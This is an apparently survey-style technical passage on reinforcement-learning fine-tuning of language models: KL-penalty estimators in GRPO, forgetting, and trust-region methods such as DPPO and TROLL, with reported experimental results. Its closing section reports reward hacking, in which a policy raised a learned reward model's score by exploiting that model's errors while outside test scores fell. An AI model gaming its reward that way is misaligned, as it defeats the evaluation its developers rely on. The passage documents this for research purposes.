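GRPO uses k3. In the two-outcome example, with (0.5, 0.5) as the policy and (0.9, 0.1) as the reference, they give:

| Estimator | First token | Second token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.588 | 1.609 | 0.511 |
| k3 | 0.212 | 0.809 | 0.511 |

The averages of k1 and k3 both equal the true divergence. The extra term in k3, u − 1, averages to zero under the policy, and in this example it reduces the standard deviation by nearly three-quarters. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative.

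Training needs the gradient of the divergence, not just its value. A change in the parameters affects the divergence by changing both the log-ratio of each token and how often the policy samples it. If the divergence estimate is in the loss, automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed and captures only the change in the log-ratios. If the estimate is in the reward, the policy gradient captures only the change in sampling.

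Suppose an update raises the log-odds of the first token by a small amount. The log-probability of that token rises by half that amount, and the log-probability of the other falls by the same amount. The policy samples both equally often, so the change in the log-ratios averages zero for k1. With k1 in the loss, the penalty therefore exerts no average pull towards the reference, whatever the value of β, and only adds noise.

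With k3 in the loss, the pull is not zero, but it belongs to KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which has the two policies in the opposite order. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that this leads to a different optimal policy:

π(y | x) = β π_ref(y | x) / ( λ − r(x, y) )

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the earlier three-response example with β = 1, this gives (0.319, 0.167, 0.514) instead of (0.353, 0.274, 0.373). The difference is much larger with a weak penalty. At β = 0.1, the response with the lowest reward keeps a probability of about 3.5%, whereas under the intended penalty it would have about one chance in 70 million. The reversed penalty is thus much stricter about abandoning anything the reference often does.

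Tang and Munos call this a bug and found it in popular open-source training programs and in the published pseudocode for GRPO. They also point out that a penalty computed separately at each token ignores how an early token affects later divergence. For example, an unusual first sentence may lead to text on which the two policies disagree much more.

Tang and Munos tested the effect of using the k3 estimator in the loss on Llama 3 models. When an 8-billion-parameter model trained on MATH problems, the intended penalty and k3 in the loss gave about the same reward at each distance from the reference. The policy stayed close to the reference, where the two orders of the KL divergence are nearly equal. In another test, a model of the same size started far from a 70-billion-parameter reference and trained only to approach it. A correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 in the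 loss barely reduced it. They suggest that the error could also matter in long reasoning runs, but they did not test this.

### Four ways to apply the penalty

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested both estimators in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH problems, checked the final answer, generated fresh responses for every update, and used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The third column below gives each method's average pull on the log-odds towards the reference in the two-outcome example.

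| Estimator | Place | Pull in the two-outcome example | Training of the language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | 0.549 (the correct value) | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | 0 | Unstable at some β for Qwen and most β for Llama |
| k3 | Reward | 0.149 | Complete or partial collapse at every β |
| k3 | Loss | 0.400 | Stable |

The collapse with k3 in the reward may happen because the penalty can push the policy away from the reference. If the two policies in the example are swapped, the policy is (0.9, 0.1) and the reference is (0.5, 0.5), so the policy uses the second token less than the reference does. The k1 estimate for that token is −1.609, which raises the reward and encourages the policy to use the token more. The k3 estimate is +2.391, which sharply lowers the reward, so the policy uses the token even less. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse more generally to the bias and high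 variance of the gradient.

Using the same estimator in both the reward and the loss captures both parts of the gradient. For k3 in the first example, the two parts add up to the correct value, 0.149 + 0.400 = 0.549. Qwen models trained this way also did better than those trained with k3 in the loss alone.

Of the two stable single placements, k1 in the reward gave the better models. At β = 0.05, its average relative gains over the other placement for Qwen were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not part of the training. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. Shah and colleagues could not explain the difference. Part of it may come from the strength of the penalty, which differs between the two placements at the same β.

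None of this shows that training with a verifiable reward and fresh responses needs a penalty. Both models did worse as β rose. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict programs' inputs and outputs, the version without a penalty did best.

The penalty was more useful when the responses were out of date. Large training systems often generate responses while updating the policy, so the responses come from an older copy of it. Shah and colleagues trained the Qwen3 model this way on arithmetic puzzles with β = 0.005 and three different delays, and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with one delay. In both experiments, training was unstable without a penalty and stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. It was again unstable with the other two placements. The penalty probably helps because it slows the policy's movement by pulling it towards a fixed reference. This keeps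 the policy closer to the copy that wrote the responses, so the penalty acts partly as a trust region.

### Forgetting without a penalty

Checking a model's final answers on a new task does not show whether it has become worse at other tasks. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured this loss by comparing GRPO without a reference penalty to supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with each method, using different settings, and compared the methods' best trade-offs between performance on the new task and older abilities.

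With GRPO, scores on the older tasks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task but lowered scores on the older tasks much more, especially after training on mathematics. The best predictor of how far those scores fell was KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), measured only on prompts from the new task.

To study this relationship more closely, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of digits and clothing, then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit, so many policies were equally good. A quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Total variation distance explained 80%, and measures of parameter change explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, the KL divergence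 explained 71%.

They also built a set of always-correct labels that stayed as close as possible to the original network's own answers. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that online training preserves old abilities because it finds a solution close to the original network, and not because of some other feature of reinforcement learning. Learning from wrong answers didn't explain the reduced forgetting either. On chemistry, an online method that used only correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO, which trained offline on both correct and incorrect answers, behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

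Online training can stay close to the reference policy because the policy can only reinforce responses it already gives. In the three-response example, suppose that response 1 (reference probability 0.7) is wrong and responses 2 (0.2) and 3 (0.1) are correct. The closest policy that is always correct drops response 1 and keeps the other two in their original proportion, at 0.667 and 0.333. Its KL divergence from the reference is 1.2 nats. Supervised training on examples that always show response 3 leads to a policy 2.3 nats away that is no more accurate.

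Shenfeld and colleagues proved that policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct policy closest to π_ref, as measured by KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref). The proof assumes that any mixture of two available policies is also available, which is not generally true of neural networks. Their best predictor of forgetting was the divergence in the opposite order, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), although KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) predicted forgetting almost as well in the digit experiment, at 93%.

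Even the closest policy that always solves a problem can be far from the reference. If the reference solves the problem with probability p, the minimum KL divergence is −ln p, which is 0.7 nats when p is 50% and 4.6 nats when p is 1%. Harder problems therefore require larger changes, which is consistent with the large movement described in the DAPO paper.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with and without the penalty. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and measured their accuracy on other tasks, including safety tests. The trade-off between learning and forgetting was similar with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it, except for the Llama models on instruction following. The penalty was therefore not the main reason that models trained with GRPO forgot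 less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues instead attribute GRPO's lower forgetting to its fresh responses. They fine-tuned models on the starting model's own correct answers. A perfect fit to these answers would give the always-correct policy closest to the starting model, but the fine-tuned models forgot much more than those trained with GRPO for a similar gain on the new task. A nearby target is evidently not enough to prevent forgetting if training on a limited set of answers overshoots it. Generating new answers at the start of each pass over the data greatly reduced the forgetting.

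*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also linked forgetting to KL divergence. Models fine-tuned on school mathematics scored lower on safety and helpfulness as their KL divergence from the starting model grew. These scores fell less in larger models.

Online training does not always prevent forgetting. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model with online DPO on chat requests alone, using a learned reward model, it became much worse at mathematics. The main experiments on forgetting used right-or-wrong rewards and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues say the relationship remains untested in the largest models, and they did not study online training on out-of-date responses. A developer who drops the penalty should therefore still test the model on tasks outside the training set.

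### What published recipes use

Developers have not settled on one practice. DeepSeek kept a reference penalty in the loss when it trained R1 and R1-Zero, an earlier version that learned to reason without supervised fine-tuning first. Many later variants of GRPO omit the penalty. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) drops it for simplicity and to save memory, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) trains models to use tools in mathematics with a rule-based check and no penalty. These variants are research recipes, so they provide little evidence of how companies train the models they sell. *DAPO* noted in 2025 that the public accounts of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 left out key training details.

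Training software reflects the same disagreement. According to Shah and colleagues, three popular programs let developers put k1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, while a fourth, Prime-RL, seems to have removed the penalty from its loss. They also cite earlier work in which regularly resetting the reference closed the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. These resets, like those in TR-DPO, loosen the limit on total drift.

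A developer can also keep a KL term but change what it measures. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch, so there was no earlier model worth staying close to. Its version of GRPO penalised distance from the rollout policy, with a weight of 0.04. Without this term, GRPO collapsed when the reward came only at the end of an episode, and its error rose during training. The term acted as a trust region, so the collapse is evidence for limiting each update, not for staying near a fixed reference.

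## Trust regions for long responses: from ratio clipping to divergence limits, 2024 to 2026

DeepSeek's first GRPO runs hardly needed a limit on each update, because they took one gradient step per batch and then generated new responses. Many later systems let the policy move further from the rollout policy before generating new responses. Reasoning models also write thousands of tokens per response, so small differences between the two policies at each token can add up.

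### Why responses go out of date

Generating long responses is slow, so developers reuse each batch. The main experiments in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used four or eight gradient steps per batch. Generating responses while training adds a further delay between generating a response and training on it.

The two policies can differ even before the first update, because the program that generates text and the one that computes gradients can give different token probabilities for the same parameters. Researchers call this training-inference mismatch. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces much of it to rounding. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The program that generates text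 may also store some numbers at lower precision.

Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse. They send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and a rounding error can change which ones. A token may then have a probability of 0.001 in the program that generated it and 0.9 in the program that trains on it, which gives a PPO ratio of 900 even though both programs use the same parameters.

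### Trust-region bounds for text

TRPO's theorem does not apply directly to text generation, because its deduction contains 1/(1 − γ)², which is infinite when there is no discount. Qi and colleagues derived a version for undiscounted responses of at most T tokens. With R(y) for the score of a response and rₜ for the ratio π_θ/π_old at token t, the surrogate is

L′(π_θ) = E[ R(y) Σₜ ( rₜ − 1 ) ]

where the average is over responses from the rollout policy. The bound is

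J(π_θ) ≥ J(π_old) + L′(π_θ) − 2ξT(T − 1)D²

Here ξ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, and D is the largest total variation distance between the two policies at any token.

The surrogate adds up the effects of changing one token at a time while the old policy generates the rest of the response. Its error comes from the new policy also generating the rest differently. Over the tokens after position t, the total variation distance between the two policies is at most (T − t)D. The deduction is the sum, over all positions, of this bound multiplied by the change at position t, the largest reward, and a factor of 2 for each of the two distances.

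With T = 4,096 and rewards between 0 and 1, the deduction is about 33.5 million times D². It reaches 1, the whole range of possible scores, when D is 0.00017. The surrogate's gain is at most TD, so the theorem can guarantee an improvement only if D is below about 0.00012. In practice, Qi and colleagues use thresholds of 0.15 and 0.2, about a thousand times higher.

They also give a bound in terms of D̄, the total variation summed over a response's tokens and averaged over responses:

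J(π_θ) ≥ J(π_old) + L′(π_θ) − 4ξD̄

This deduction doesn't grow with the square of the length, so it is usually much smaller for long responses. But the bound can never guarantee an improvement; it can only limit how much an update harms the policy. The surrogate can gain at most 2ξD̄, half the deduction, which happens when all the probability that moves goes from the worst possible reward to the best.

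### Discarding whole responses

Li and colleagues looked for tighter bounds. KL divergences add up along a response, and Pinsker's inequality takes a square root, so the total variation between the texts that the two policies have written by position t grows no faster than √t. This reduces the growth of the error bound from T² to T^1.5. A developer who also knows the total variation between the policies' distributions over whole responses can use a bound that grows only in proportion to T:

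error ≤ 4T × (largest total variation at any token) × (total variation over whole responses)

The example uses responses of 4,096 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1. The largest divergence at any token is 0.0001 nats in KL and 0.005 in total variation, and the total variation over whole responses is 0.05.

| Bound | Growth with length | Largest possible error in the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 839 |
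| With Pinsker's inequality | T^1.5 | 24.7 |
| With total variation over whole responses | T | 4.1 |

The example Li and colleagues give doesn't support their claim to the first non-vacuous guarantee of steady improvement for long responses. A total variation of 0.05 over whole responses already limits the change in average score to at most 0.05, so a bound of 4.1 on the surrogate's error adds no information. The bound shrinks with the square of the step, so it becomes informative for small enough updates. In this example, the update would have to be about 80 times smaller before the possible error fell below the largest possible gain.

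Trust Region Masking (TRM) measures the KL divergence between the rollout policy and the current policy at each token in a response. If the divergence exceeds a threshold δ at any token, TRM drops the whole response from the update. The argument for this is that the surrogate objective's error builds up along a response, so one token with a large divergence makes the entire response unreliable.

The guarantee requires the KL divergence to stay below δ in every context the policy could reach, and discarding responses doesn't remove that requirement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that TRM discards nothing when this condition holds, and that the guarantee is invalid when it doesn't. They also prove a bound that doesn't need the condition, but it subtracts the share of responses discarded. They recommend that at least 70% of responses pass, and at exactly 70% this deduction alone is 0.3 on a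 scale from 0 to 1.

TRM may still be useful as a filter. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on competition mathematics and tested it on the 2025 AIME. Training was less stable with PPO's clipping than with unclipped ratios. TRM with δ = 0.05 nats kept training stable, and so did a limit of 0.001 nats on the average KL per token. When doubled, each limit failed on its own, but the two worked together. These results come from one model and one kind of task, and a δ of 0.05 is 500 times the value in the worked example.

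PPO does not clip a token's ratio when the ratio is high and the advantage is negative. If mismatch gives such a token a ratio of 900, its gradient is multiplied by 900.

TRM also discards long responses more often than short ones. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, TRM keeps 66% of responses with 4,096 tokens but only 19% of those with 16,384. This bias matters for reasoning because hard problems often need long solutions. Li and colleagues propose criteria that average over tokens to reduce it.

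### What ratio clipping gets wrong

PPO checks only the probability ratio r of the sampled token, whereas the theory concerns the whole distribution over the next token. The total variation between the old and new policies is half the average of |r − 1| over tokens sampled from the old policy. PPO in effect estimates that average from a single token, which can be very misleading when the vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens.

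Qi and colleagues give an example in which PPO blocks a small change in probability but allows one 19 times as large. When a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, it moves by only about 0.01, but the ratio is 100, far above PPO's usual limit of 1.2. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves the probability by 0.19, but PPO allows it because the ratio is 0.81, just inside the lower limit of 0.8. Wang and colleagues had found the same bias against unlikely actions in 2019, on problems with far fewer actions.

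Training-inference mismatch adds noise especially to the ratios of rare tokens. When Qi and colleagues compared the training and inference programs' probabilities for the same 30-billion-parameter model, the ratios varied widely for unlikely tokens, while the total variation distance stayed small.

They also listed the tokens that GRPO clipped most often while training a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The list includes numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Thus" and "Since". They take this as evidence that clipping interferes with reasoning. But the list also includes "the" and the comma, and a count favours common tokens, so it is weak evidence by itself.

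Better support comes from a direct test by Qi and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with GRPO and removed the clipping limits for tokens to which the rollout policy gave a probability below 0.1. Removing both the upper and lower limits made the model learn substantially faster and worked better than removing either alone. Removing only the upper limit kept the policy's choices varied but brought little gain in speed. With only the lower limit removed, early learning was fast, but the policy then lost variety and its reward fell.

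### A higher limit, capped weights and whole-response ratios

DAPO raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and kept the lower one at 0.8, so that useful but unlikely tokens could gain probability faster. The change is small for very rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.0001 can now rise to 0.000128 in an update, instead of 0.00012. In the 1.7-billion-parameter test, which already used DAPO's higher limit, relaxing the lower limit mattered more for speed.

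CISPO, introduced with the MiniMax-M1 model in 2025, keeps the gradient of every token and caps only its weight. The update uses

min( rₜ, C ) · Aₜ · ∇ ln π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

With C = 5, a token whose ratio is 100 counts five times instead of a hundred times. The cap prevents a few tokens from dominating an update, but CISPO keeps pushing a token's probability however far it has moved. In tests by Qi and colleagues, CISPO collapsed suddenly on a mixture-of-experts model and got gradually worse on an 8-billion-parameter one. They were comparing it with their own method, so CISPO's developers might have obtained better results with other settings.

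Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) computes one ratio for the whole response instead of one per token, to make updates more stable. *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) used it as a baseline. On Qwen3-8B, GSPO diverged and ended with no correct answers. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it solved 9% of held-out problems, compared with 32% to 33% for the other clipped algorithms. These runs are weak evidence against GSPO because they mostly used a training program's default settings, which may not have suited it.

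### DPPO: limiting the probability that moves

Qi and colleagues replaced the ratio check with a divergence check and called the result divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO). DPPO ignores a token's gradient only when the divergence between the rollout and current policies at that position exceeds a threshold and the update would push the token's probability further from its old value. PPO's clipping has the same structure, with |r − 1| in place of the divergence.

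Storing the full distribution at every position would take too much memory, so DPPO uses one of two approximations. The binary version treats the vocabulary as two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. Its total variation is the change in the sampled token's probability, |π_old − π_θ|. The top-K version tracks the sampled token and the 20 most likely tokens separately, and groups the rest together.

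Applying the rules to the two changes described earlier shows how they differ:

| Rule | Rare token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 | Common token falls from 0.99 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 | blocked (100) | allowed (0.81) |
| DAPO, ratio between 0.8 and 1.28 | blocked (100) | allowed (0.81) |
| CISPO, weight capped at 5 | allowed, with weight 5 | allowed, with weight 0.81 |
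| DPPO, total variation up to 0.15 | allowed (0.0099) | blocked (0.19) |
| DPPO, total variation up to 0.2 | allowed (0.0099) | allowed (0.19) |
| DPPO, KL up to 0.05 nats | allowed (0.0095) | blocked (0.18) |

Qi and colleagues set the threshold at 0.2 in most of their larger experiments with total variation. This threshold allows the same change they use to criticise PPO, though the KL version blocks it.

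The binary check also misses probability that moves between unsampled actions. In the earlier example with three actions, the sampled action keeps its probability while nearly all of one unsampled action's probability moves to the other. The binary divergence is zero, but the top-K check would measure a total variation of 0.25. This seems to matter little in practice, since the two versions trained a 30-billion-parameter model about equally well. The open-source training program verl includes only the binary versions because they are simpler, according to its guide *Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO)* (2026).

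### Whether a limit is needed, and relative to what

Qi and colleagues tested whether the small learning rates used for language models, often around one in a million, make each update safe without any limit. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should eventually reach 100%. Each batch had eight responses to each of 64 problems, and training took four gradient steps per batch.

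Without a limit, the difference between the training and inference probabilities grew until performance collapsed. Capping the ratios, as CISPO does, made performance collapse sooner. DPPO kept the difference small and reached nearly perfect scores. The experiment used a low-precision number format chosen to expose numerical problems, so a system with a smaller difference might train stably for longer without a limit.

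The limit also had to measure distance from the policy that generated the responses. Many training programs instead recompute the old policy's token probabilities with the training software and limit the distance from those, which leaves out the mismatch between the training software and the program that generated the text. MiniRL, a PPO variant with this design, collapsed, and so did the KL version of DPPO when Qi and colleagues made the same change to it. This fits the theory, in which the surrogate is an average over the policy that generated the responses. Using the original probabilities also avoids recomputing them, which Qi and colleagues estimate saves about 25% of training costs.

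Qi and colleagues then looked for the smallest restriction that would keep training stable. It was enough to ignore tokens with negative advantages whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5, which accounted for at most 0.5% of updates. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose, as was a threshold of 0.5 measured from the recomputed probabilities. The researchers suggest that strongly penalising a token to which the model assigns a high probability can damage what it has learned.

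A threshold of 0.5 is nearly 3,000 times 0.00017, the value at which the bound for 4,096 tokens stops being informative. Blocking a few extreme changes therefore kept these runs stable, and the theorem doesn't explain why that was enough. The result is also evidence against discarding whole responses, since ignoring individual tokens kept training stable.

### Larger runs with DPPO

The main comparison used five set-ups and about 13,000 mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. Four set-ups used a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, and the fifth used a dense model with 8 billion. The baselines were CISPO and GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit. All methods measured change from the probabilities assigned by the program that generated the text.

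DPPO learned faster than GRPO and finished with higher scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME in all five set-ups. GRPO collapsed in the set-up that started from a model already trained to reason. Qi and colleagues also tried recording which experts the model used during generation and using the same ones in training. DPPO without this technique beat the baselines with it, and adding it improved DPPO further.

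DPPO was also easier to tune. Results with the 30-billion-parameter model hardly changed when the total variation threshold varied from 0.1 to 0.2 or the KL threshold from 0.05 to 0.15, while GRPO's results varied more with the upper clipping limit. In smaller tests that covered a different model family, abstract puzzles and Sudoku, DPPO beat ratio clipping in most settings.

### TROLL: projecting each token's distribution

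Like PPO's clipping, DPPO does not pull back a token that has moved too far. Becker and colleagues proposed a stricter method, Trust Region Optimization for Large Language models (TROLL). At each position, TROLL replaces the new distribution with the closest one that satisfies a KL limit:

minimise KL(π̂ ‖ π_θ) subject to KL(π̂ ‖ π_old) ≤ ε

The solution is a weighted geometric average of the old and new distributions,

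π̂ ∝ exp( ( η ln π_old + ln π_θ ) / ( η + 1 ) )

where η is a number that the program finds separately for each token. If the new distribution already satisfies the limit, η is zero and nothing changes. As η grows, the result approaches the old distribution. Suppose that there are only two tokens and that the first falls from 0.99 to 0.80. With η = 1, the projected probability is 0.95, and the KL divergence from the old policy drops from 0.43 to 0.04 nats.

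TROLL computes PPO's ratio from the projected distribution and passes gradients through the projection, so a token at the limit still contributes to learning. The projection is used only during training, and the model itself could keep moving away. Unlike clipping, TROLL therefore adds a penalty that pulls the model's own distribution back towards the projected one.

Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, too many to store a probability for each one at every position. TROLL keeps the most likely tokens until they cover 99.999% of the probability, up to a maximum of 64. This usually takes 5 to 10 tokens. The overhead depends on the vocabulary's size, not the network's, so it matters less for larger models.

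Becker and colleagues replaced clipping with TROLL in five algorithms and trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on problems held out from the training dataset and on a collection of other mathematics tests. REINFORCE++ is similar to GRPO but normalises advantages over the whole batch.

| Algorithm | Held-out problems, clipping | Held-out problems, TROLL | Other tests, clipping | Other tests, TROLL |
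|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0 | 69.1 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| Dr. GRPO | 65.3 | 67.4 | 54.9 | 54.6 |
| PPO | 60.2 | 71.5 | 50.8 | 59.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6 | 72.8 | 52.0 | 57.8 |
| GSPO | 0.0 | 70.6 | 0.0 | 58.0 |

TROLL improved every algorithm on the held-out problems. On the other tests, PPO and REINFORCE++ gained 6 to 8 points, but GRPO gained only one point and Dr. GRPO lost slightly. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, these algorithms gained about 3 to 4 points on the other tests, except GSPO, which gained 21 because clipping had failed.

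The gains were larger for writing code. With GRPO, TROLL raised success rates by 7 to 18 points across Qwen3 models, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with TROLL beat a 4-billion-parameter one trained with clipping. Llama models trained with clipping often needed many steps before they began to learn school mathematics, while those trained with TROLL started much sooner.

TROLL also handled larger batches better, in which more responses are out of date by the time they are used for training. It projected about as many tokens as PPO clipped, so the improvement doesn't come just from restricting more of them. A tighter KL limit slowed learning without worsening the final result, while a looser one made the final result worse. Becker and colleagues tested only dense models of up to 14 billion parameters, so their results don't cover the mixture-of-experts models in which mismatch is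 most severe.

### Tests with learned rewards

The reported experiments with TRM and TROLL use mathematics or code, where a program can check the answer. Qi and colleagues also tested DPPO with rewards from a learned reward model. They trained Gemma-2-9B-It on UltraFeedback and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Anthropic's dialogue data, and in both cases DPPO raised the reward faster and further than GRPO.

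They then tested a Qwen3 model of the same size, trained on UltraFeedback, on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | Win rate, corrected for length | Raw win rate | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.4 | 69.4 | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 77.1 | 72.2 | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 80.9 | 79.9 | 2,003 |

On AlpacaEval, DPPO led GRPO by 3.8 points with the length correction and 7.7 points without it. Qi and colleagues took the DPPO figures from step 150 because later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval. Choosing a checkpoint by its score on the same test used to report the result tends to inflate that result.

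The learned reward kept rising after that point, from 51.3 at step 150 to 70.3 at step 450 for DPPO and from 36.7 to 45.2 for GRPO. Qi and colleagues attribute the falling AlpacaEval scores to reward hacking, the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022. A better limit on each update let the policy raise the reward model's score more efficiently, including by exploiting its errors, and the researchers still needed an outside test to decide when to stop.
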